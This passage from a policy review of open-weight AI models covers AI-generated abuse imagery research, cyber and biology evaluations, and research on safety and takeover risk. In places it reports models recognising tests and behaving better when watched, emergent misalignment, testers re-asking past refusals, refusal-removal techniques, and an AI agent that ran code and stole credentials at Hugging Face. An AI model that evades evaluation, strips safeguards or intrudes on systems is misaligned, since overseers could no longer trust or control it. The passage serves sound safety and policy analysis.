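These observations come from people who care a great deal about anonymity. A teenager who wants a nude picture of a classmate probably cares less, and may use whatever app turns up in an advertisement. So the preference for open models on dark web forums doesn't show how most abuse imagery is made. Closed services have contributed too, most visibly xAI's Grok. Kale and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, still state that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models and that most models adapted to produce it are built on open ones, but they give no figure for either share. An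 app may also run on an open model without its users knowing.

People who modify models could come to play a smaller role in this abuse. The IWF reports that some newer models can reproduce a child's likeness from a single picture, without an adapter. Laws and platform rules that target specially modified models would then catch less of the abuse, and preventing it would depend more on what the original developer had released.

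### Downloadable models of real people

The evidence on adults is better in one respect, because modifiers have shared their work on public websites where researchers can count it. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", nearly all meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times from Civitai's opening in November 2022 to the end of 2024. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters. A modifier could make one with a consumer graphics card and as few as 20 photographs, fewer than many people have on a public profile.

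Some of the "celebrities" were little known. More than 1,000 of the models had tags that referred to Instagram, and one showed a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The supply was also quite concentrated, with about 2,800 users uploading all the models and one of them uploading 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500.

Hawkins and colleagues examined the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of two popular families of open image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified about 2,000 versions that imitated real people, 96% of which depicted women. Civitai hosted more than nine-tenths of these imitations. The researchers found no sign in any description that the person depicted had consented.

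The researchers didn't generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't observe how people used the models. Only 257 of the roughly 2,000 likeness models had names that suggested sexual use, usually because the woman depicted had worked in adult films. In the larger collection, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit tag. But Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave creators a reason to be discreet, and a likeness model with an innocent description can still produce sexual images. The 15 million downloads therefore don't measure how much abuse took place. Some users will have made harmless pictures and others hundreds of abusive ones, in proportions that outsiders can't determine. Hawkins did the research while working for Google DeepMind, which sells closed image generators.

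### Which video models people use for sexual content

Kamachee and colleagues asked whether a few developers account for most of the problem in video. In October 2025, they listed the ten families of open video models that had a version with more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the previous month. To count mentions of each family in sexual and in other content, they examined more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most had no usable search count. That left six Reddit forums (three of them sexual), Civitai, and a site that preserves models Civitai has removed.

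They searched each place for the names of the models and calculated each family's share of the hits. One family did especially well in sexual content:

| What Kamachee and colleagues counted | Family's share of sexual content | Family's share of other content |
|---|---|---|
| Search hits on Reddit | 40% | 16% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive site | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% |

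On Reddit, a second model family had an even larger share, 46%. Together the two accounted for 86% of the hits in the sexual forums, compared with 40% in the general forums. Sexual video made with open models appears to depend on very few developers.

The 94% figure is the weakest evidence that this family especially appeals to people making sexual content. The family also produced 91% of the other videos, so nearly everyone on Civitai was using it. The video count also covered only four of the ten families. The Reddit and model counts are better evidence, because the family's share of sexual content there was well above its share of everything else.

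A search hit also doesn't necessarily reflect an act of abuse. It may be a question or a complaint about a model, and several hits may refer to the same video. More importantly, the researchers counted all sexual content, including videos of invented adults. Because searching for NCII directly would have been unethical and in some cases illegal, they assumed that a model popular for sexual videos in general is also popular for NCII. The assumption is reasonable because both uses require much the same abilities, but they couldn't test it. Their sources were all in English. The measurements are evidence of which open models dominate, but they can't show how much abuse would remain if those models had never been released.

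Kamachee and colleagues also read what the ten developers had published about preventing abuse. Most said nothing about removing sexual material from their training data, and none reported testing whether fine-tuning could restore a model's ability to generate it. The researchers wrote to all ten and got one brief reply. They conclude that a developer contributes to foreseeable and avoidable harm by training a realistic video model without effective filtering and publishing its weights without adequate safeguards.

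### Harm to victims

The IWF has followed the case of a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, who was abused by someone she trusted between the ages of three and eight. Pictures of the abuse circulated widely. Offenders have trained adapters on those pictures and share the adapters for free. Anyone who downloads one can create new scenes of her as a child, so a survivor can no longer know that the number of images is finite. Another offender shared links to models of 128 victims.

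The IWF cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% had been recognised. The survey predates modern image generators, which can only add to the number of images in circulation. Another survivor, Megan, worries that altered images could make it look as though she had enjoyed the abuse.

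AI tools also create victims who have never been physically abused. A girl whose classmates made nude pictures of her when she was 14 said that "even though it's not my body", she felt the same shame and guilt as over a real photo. Some girls told the Children's Commissioner for England that they post less online to protect themselves, which the commissioner compared to not walking home alone at night. Ding and colleagues describe the same withdrawal among adult women. For a camp that cares about who can take part in public life, this withdrawal is a harm beyond the individual victim's distress.

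More children are seeking help. In Britain, under-18s can use the Report Remove service to have sexual images of themselves taken down. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), the service had received 420 reports of images that children believed to be faked or altered by early October, against 397 in all of 2025. Some of the children are victims of extortion. The IWF has heard from girls who were terrified that their parents or friends would see nude images of them that blackmailers had made with AI.

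Synthetic images also make investigations harder. The IWF's analysts sometimes realise that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the event never took place. Police without that knowledge may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a picture of a real child who is in danger.

In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) reject the argument that fully synthetic images are a harmless substitute that might keep offenders away from real children. They argue that the material can draw new people into offending, get users accustomed to more extreme content and weaken whatever had restrained them. The IWF supports the point with a Finnish survey of 5,171 people who view child abuse material, 37% of whom said they had sought contact with a child after viewing it. However, the survey dates from 2021 and concerns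 abuse material in general. It also can't show whether viewing led people to seek contact or whether the people most likely to seek contact also view the most.

The evidence on substitution is therefore weak on both sides. The case for restriction doesn't depend on resolving that question, because a model trained on Olivia's pictures harms her regardless of its effect on the user. The uncertainty matters mainly for images that depict no identifiable child, and even these add to police work.

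### What they ask for

The first set of demands concerns developers. The IWF wants companies to design for child safety from the start and wants the law to require tests before any AI model reaches the market. Kamachee and colleagues want developers to keep sexual material out of the training data, add safeguards after training, and test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to bypass them. They also suggest releasing models in stages, though they acknowledge that this may burden universities and small firms more than large companies. Kale and colleagues want governments to require developers to disclose whether they searched their training data for CSAM.

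Requiring tests of whether a model can generate CSAM would conflict with US law, which makes deliberately generating it a crime even for testing. Kale and colleagues therefore ask lawmakers to let a few vetted institutions run such tests securely. The British government has said it will authorise bodies such as the IWF to do so. These tests could cover image generators too small to meet computation thresholds.

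Hawkins and colleagues direct most of their demands at hosting platforms. They want these sites to enforce their own rules, ban people who repeatedly upload offending models, and ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. Bans might do a lot, since a small group of users made so many of the models on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues want platforms to look for models designed for abuse without waiting for complaints. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to impose liability on anyone who intentionally develops or distributes a model built to produce CSAM or to undress children. The IWF supports making such conduct a crime, banning apps that undress people in photographs, and treating AI-made abuse material the same as other abuse material.

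None of these demands amounts to a general ban on open models. Kamachee and colleagues say that developers and platforms can substantially reduce the harm without one, and that open models benefit safety research and spread power more widely. One of them, Stella Biderman, works at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models itself. Stephen Casper, a joint first author, also led the paper that called for auditors to have access to weights. The group wants both outside scrutiny of models and more care before release.

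They also answer the objection that restrictions are pointless because capable models are already in circulation. Many of the people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and an extra hour of difficulty may be enough to stop them. They compare this to piracy, where research found that removing links to illegal copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find the copies. This is a good argument for protecting people from their classmates, but it is much weaker for dark web forums, whose members spend months learning to use these tools and will keep the models they have.

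The standard a model has to meet determines how restrictive the demands are in practice. InternetUA quotes the IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, as saying that technology companies must develop tools that nobody could use for such abuse. Taken literally, that would rule out any open model that can make realistic pictures of people, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. Kamachee and colleagues accept that no defence is perfect and ask whether the developer took reasonable precautions. A start-up that filtered its training data and tested its video model could publish the weights under their standard, but probably not under Swirsky's.

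## The catastrophic-risk case for restriction: releases that cannot be withdrawn

A safeguard that stops most teenagers from making nude pictures of their classmates is worth having even if it fails against experts. Catastrophic-risk researchers who want restrictions on open weights are worried about engineered pandemics and attacks on critical computer systems, where one successful attacker may be enough. Their argument has four steps:

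1. AI models are getting better at tasks that would help someone carry out such an attack, and open models are not far behind closed ones.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do with the model.
3. A release is permanent.
4. Someone therefore has to find a dangerous capability before the developer publishes the weights.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (September 2023). They thought some models likely to appear in the near future might be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Since then, government testers have measured what open models can do in a cyber attack, and China has become the main source of the strongest open models, which puts their developers beyond the reach of American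 or British law.

### How far open models trail in cyber attacks

The evidence of rising capability is strongest for cyber attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models on hacking tasks since 2023. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level tasks. AISI reports that Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview succeeds at them 73% of the time.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. They then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

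The testers also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that leading open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

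The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking. However, a long run on the network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either Opus model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

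A lag in months also measures only how quickly open models caught up in the past. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat those jumps equally fast.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. According to AISI, GPT-5.5, a closed model released about three months earlier, had done so in three of ten.

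Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, while the best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, since it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was built in on purpose. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

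Lyptus Research found a similar lag between open and closed models, about 5.7 months, in a study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study rates models by how long the tasks they can handle would take a human. Since 2024 that length has doubled about every 5.7 months, so a lag of the same size means that open models can handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed models can. That difference is large at any one time, but it gives defenders less than half a year before open models catch up to the current level of the best closed ones.

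### What biology tests have found

AISI's cyber estimate can't be applied to other capabilities, and the evidence on biology is thinner. OpenAI set a precedent in August 2025 by testing a worst case before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned version did worse on all but one test than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned version was generally more capable than other open models, but on most tests one of those models already scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release added minimal risk.

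OpenAI had not fine-tuned the competing models in the same way, so its comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. This strengthens its conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, but also means that other open models may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested.

In November 2026, the American company Reflection published a broader comparison of 13 open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied its open model Beam. One virology test has 107 questions about laboratory methods. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Blind guessing would score about 6% at best, because even four statements allow 16 possible selections. Human experts scored 21.1%, Beam 52% and GLM-5.2 56.4%.

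Another test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert, and all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. Reflection also had the models plan work on DNA sequences. Given three attempts, 11 of the 13 could divide all ten sequences into pieces suitable for ordering and reassembly. They were less reliable at getting sequences past the screening software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Kimi K3 had the highest average score on that task, 46.2%.

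Nobody ordered any DNA or did any laboratory work, and three AI models graded the screening task. Someone who can answer questions about growing a virus may still fail to grow one. The results are good evidence that open models have expert knowledge but much weaker evidence that a novice could use them to build a weapon.

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its own rules means no material change compared with similar open models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise found that its model performed at or below the level of comparable open models on chemical and biological tests. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a large one.

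Reflection's tests compared only open models, so they don't show how far these trail closed ones in biology. The non-profit SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The update put open models less than a year behind closed ones. If that gap also holds for biology, the best open models have probably reached the same level by now, without safeguards that their developers can enforce.

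These tests also concern chatbots and agents. Scientists use other models, trained on genetic sequences, for tasks such as predicting the effect of a mutation. When *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposed a way to test these models for misuse, no comparable framework existed.

### Safeguards and monitoring

Attackers often have no need to remove an open model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI's testers got round this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set. Where a model does refuse, other people may already have done the work. Thousands of versions with the refusals stripped out are available on Hugging Face, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight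 models ever be safe?*

The testers in the Kimi K3 assessment switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, so the four-to-seven-month lag doesn't reflect what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from those models. That person has to deal with refusals, filters and a company that can close the account, and may find a somewhat weaker open model that doesn't refuse requests more useful than the best closed one. Bengio and colleagues note that open models can also help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed models, because attackers can search on their own computers without a provider noticing.

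Safeguards on closed models are far from secure. The 2025 update found that skilled attackers still got past them about half the time when they had ten attempts. But a provider can at least notice the attempts and respond.

Some monitoring of open models is also possible, because most people could run a model as large as Kimi K3 only on rented cloud servers, and the cloud company knows who its customers are. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. This gives a government some control over individuals and small groups, but very little over a hostile state with its own data centres. That control will weaken as developers fit the same capabilities into smaller models.

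### What permanence adds

A model can become more dangerous after its release as users give it better tools, fine-tune it and let it work for longer. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex went from handling tasks of about 3 hours to tasks of more than 10 when the researchers let it process ten million tokens (fragments of text) instead of two million. If testers underestimate a closed model, its developer can add safeguards later, but published weights can't be recalled, so the developer of an open model has to allow before release for improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

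On the other hand, companies repair software flaws, so a model that can break into today's systems will be less useful against those of 2030 if their owners install the repairs. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

Permanence also matters most for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, because withholding the second does little good if the first is already on thousands of disks. Regulators would therefore have to identify that first model before its release, wherever its developer is, and they could not undo a mistake.

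### Testing before publication

Kimi K3 shows how little time testers can have. Moonshot AI launched it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their assessment on 23 July, though nothing obliged Moonshot to wait for it. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and their overall score for its cyber capability came from a single benchmark.

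Developers also choose their own tests. Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI judged gpt-oss under its own framework without external oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Zhang adds that in the same month, despite extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go undetected.

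If tests can't prove that a model is safe, a rule against publishing any model that might be dangerous would eventually block every capable one, while a rule against publishing only models that fail a test would let some dangerous ones through. Bengio and colleagues don't choose between these rules because their report makes no policy recommendations. They say that developers shouldn't release open models without evaluating the risks, and that the tests must account for people fine-tuning the model or removing its protections. They accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks.

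There is some evidence that developers will reduce a model's dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights. On 24 October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it had not yet published, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A separate problem is how well such a reduction survives fine-tuning.

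### Amodei's three measures

Dario Amodei set out his position in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. He denied that Anthropic wants a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Open weights are irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He also worries about cyber and biological attacks and about models that don't do what their makers intend, and he thinks open models probably are riskier in these cases, for the reasons already given. But barring American businesses from using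 them wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposes three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

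Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, and the first two measures would slow some of its competitors. Amodei denies that this is his aim, and the testing rule would also apply to his own company. But the statement doesn't specify what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If its developer can't make it safe, the only effective remedy is to withhold the weights, so enforcing mandatory testing would mean banning some releases.

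Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and thinks China might agree to it, since it has as much to fear from a pandemic as anyone. Chinese policy does not rule this out. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for openness in a July 2026 speech, but also for security and "controllability", and that his government has yet to decide how to balance the two.

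### Does biology favour attackers?

Amodei wrote his statement partly in reply to an industry letter supporting open weights, and he rejects its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the counterexample of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Giving both sides the same model might therefore help the attacker much more.

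Defenders did somewhat better in the vaccine example than he suggests. American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. But vaccinating most of the world took much longer, and the virus killed millions of people in the meantime.

A controlled trial would count against his claim if novices using a capable model with its safeguards removed did no better at real laboratory work than novices using a search engine. So would evidence that attackers still can't get past some step outside the model, such as buying the DNA. Reflection's screening results are slightly discouraging on this point, although they come from software alone. Defence might also become faster. Bengio and colleagues list early detection networks and vaccine stockpiles as possible measures, and neither has to wait for a new vaccine.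 They found little evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related threats, and they consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain.

Amodei presents the claim as a worry and wants it settled by rigorous testing before release. Such tests could settle only half of it, because they can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how fast a country can detect an outbreak or vaccinate its population.

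### Stricter demands

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, go further than Amodei. They want shared standards that set thresholds for open release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They suggest that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, as with restricted medical databases. Although the most capable models would then no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, Özcan and colleagues present the scheme as a way to protect openness. They fear that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether.

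Seger and colleagues' position amounted to at least a temporary ban on the most dangerous models, and the Tech Policy Press commentary called for outlawing models that fail their tests. But no government seems to have a procedure for this. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

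People with more extreme fears about AI don't necessarily want stricter rules on open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the greatest danger is AI systems improving themselves until nobody can contain them, and that the remedy is to stop frontier development altogether. danielms, who works for a company that serves open models, argues that this doesn't require a ban on open weights, because current open models aren't capable enough to start improving themselves and smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for it. danielms also believes that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research and that their lead is probably growing. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may therefore worry more about what these companies do in private than about what Moonshot or Z.ai publishes. Open models' shrinking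 lag in cyber attacks is more alarming to someone who fears terrorists and criminals.

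## The catastrophic-risk case for openness: safety research and defence

Some catastrophic-risk researchers think that publishing weights makes the worst outcomes less likely. Like danielms, they mainly fear that people will lose control of AI, and they expect that danger to come from the leading companies' systems. Preventing it will take a lot of research into how models work and why they misbehave. Most of the people who could do this research don't work for those companies, so they need models they can download.

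### Who makes the argument

The non-profit research group EleutherAI, which wanted to build and publish a language model like OpenAI's GPT-3, was an early advocate of openness for safety research. Its *Why release a large language model* argues that some important safety research is possible only on large trained models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to study, and the group wanted to study them before more dangerous ones arrived. It would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, later argued for open research before the US Senate. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she asked for more funding and warned that growing secrecy endangered American leadership in AI safety.

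Related arguments have appeared on blogs and forums, including Beren Millidge's *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023), Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, and Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). None of these three researchers wants every model released. Elizabeth Seger and Stephen Casper, who have urged caution, also see value in openness. Both contributed to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). *Open Technical Problems* finds clear benefits in open models and expects a good future to include both open and closed ones.

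Technology companies use similar language in the industry letter that Amodei answered, which suggests that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety (Microsoft, 2026). Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that Nvidia, which sells AI chips, benefits when many organisations train and run their own models. He adds that academics have an interest too, since research like his depends on open models. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the letter is a weaker guide than Greenblatt's post, which estimates how many people open releases might kill.

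### Why safety research needs weights

Millidge guessed in 2023 that even the largest companies each had no more than about 50 people working on alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend) and interpretability (finding out how it works inside). He argued that universities and hobbyists could supply far more researchers. Those at companies might get more done per person, he argued, but they explore fewer ideas because they work in large teams and follow one another closely.

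He then imagined that nobody had published a large language model from 2019 onwards, after Google's BERT. Outsiders would have kept studying BERT and some image classifiers, but would have missed nearly everything they later learned about how GPT-2 and Llama work internally.

Open models also help people make AI more capable, which could make the danger arrive sooner. Millidge thinks restrictions would still hurt safety research more than capability research. Companies can build most products on an API and train powerful models without anyone else's weights, whereas interpretability researchers need the model itself. Much of the case depends on this difference, which he does not measure. Greenblatt agrees that safety research benefits somewhat more than other research, but he thinks the help to outside capability research is probably harmful.

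*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds that closed models allow only limited interpretability work, while access to the weights is enough for many of the questions researchers ask.

Research on safeguards has depended on access to model weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open models, lists findings that outsiders made by studying weights. One is that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. That finding showed how shallow the safeguards were, but it also gave people an easy way to remove them.

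Companies could do more of this work themselves and publish it. Biderman told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that public research on filtering dangerous material out of training data is rare because it is expensive. She said OpenAI and Anthropic can afford it but reveal very little about how they train their models.

### Evaluation awareness in 15 open models

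Safety testers worry that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured this ability in 15 models from four families, with between 270 million and 70 billion weights. The researchers, mostly from universities, trained probes, which are simple formulas that use a model's internal numbers to predict whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. A probe's score is the share of pairs, each with one prompt of each kind, that it ranks correctly, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

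The researchers took the best probe for each model and calculated how far its score was from 0.5. This distance grew with the model's size along a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplied the distance by roughly the same factor. They hope to use the curve to forecast the behaviour of larger models, but it must eventually flatten because the distance can't exceed 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also relays a warning that probes may respond to the format of test prompts rather than to a model's recognition that it is being tested.

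Customers of a closed AI service see only the model's text, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The model's owner can also examine its internal activations, as Anthropic did with Claude 4.5. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that the model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but unsafe behaviour increased when Anthropic altered its activations to suppress evaluation awareness. One trial had a misalignment rate of 8%. Outsiders can't repeat that experiment on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access.

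### Tracing emergent misalignment

Researchers have also used open weights to look for the causes of bad behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three such versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a Chinese model with about 3 billion weights. The researchers traced the behaviour to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some of these heads were in the same places in all three versions.

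To test whether the heads helped cause the behaviour, the researchers chose five in each version and replaced their output with what the same heads produced before the harmful fine-tuning. The model then gave fewer misaligned answers than when they replaced other heads in the same layers. They also copied the activity of the three shared heads from one version into another, where it reproduced the effect of the recipient's own heads on a set of fixed responses. All three versions came from the same original model, so the pattern may not hold in other models.

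This experiment was impossible through an ordinary API, which doesn't let customers replace individual heads. But Jan Betley and colleagues, who described emergent misalignment in 2025, discovered it in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o model through the company's fine-tuning service. Millidge therefore exaggerated when he wrote that researchers could do almost nothing to align a model through an API. They can discover a good deal that way, though they usually need the weights to explain what they find.

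### Whether small or older models would do

A rule against publishing new frontier models would not have prevented either study, because neither used a model near the frontier. Qwen2.5-3B dates from 2024 and runs on a good laptop. The evaluation-awareness study needed models of many sizes, since small ones alone couldn't have shown the trend, but Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the largest of them.

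In 2025, a commenter on Greenblatt's post made a similar point, writing that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and preferred versions with 8 billion or 32 billion weights. Someone pointed out in reply that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones.

The best reason to want larger models is that some behaviour hardly appears in small ones. EleutherAI cited the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which became noticeable only in large models. If models get better at recognising tests as they grow, a model with 3 billion weights may be too small for researchers to study serious attempts to fool testers. Millidge doubted that GPT-2 would be enough to solve alignment, but he thought that if everyone could coordinate, it would be best to pause at around the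 level of GPT-3 and learn from it before advancing slowly.

Researchers can now download much stronger models than GPT-3, and nobody can take those copies back. The research argument is therefore a strong objection to banning all open weights but a much weaker one to withholding the next record-breaking model. Supervised access could weaken the argument further. Thinking Machines wants vetted safety researchers to have access to a model's internals before its public release, and Greenblatt says better access to closed models would make open ones substantially less valuable.

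### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt estimated that openly releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. An added chance of 0.1% a year would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. His estimate is higher because he thinks the added chance is somewhat higher and because a few pandemics could be far worse.

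He doubts that the economic benefits would justify so many deaths. But he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. On these figures, a year of open releases would be justified if the resulting safety research and greater public awareness of what AI can do reduced the larger danger by one part in 16,000.

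A reduction this small seems easy to achieve, but open releases could also increase the larger danger, for instance by helping more groups build powerful systems. An increase of one part in 16,000 would add as much harm as the pandemics. The conclusion depends on whether the tiny effect is an increase or a reduction, and nobody has measured it.

Greenblatt calls the harm from such releases "a large tax in blood" and doesn't campaign for them. He advises people who mainly fear a takeover not to campaign against them either. He would probably oppose open release once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Millidge's support would also end if open models led the frontier, or if developers published agents that could escape their users and run independently on the internet.

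Ngo wanted open models to stay a year or two behind closed ones so the world could prepare for the risks. AISI has since measured a much shorter gap in cyber-attack capability. Arguments for openness that rely on a long delay therefore no longer apply to the strongest open models, at least for cyber attacks.

### The Hugging Face investigation

People who defend computer systems want open models for a different reason. A closed model may refuse to handle attack code even when the user is trying to stop an attack. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the agent collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

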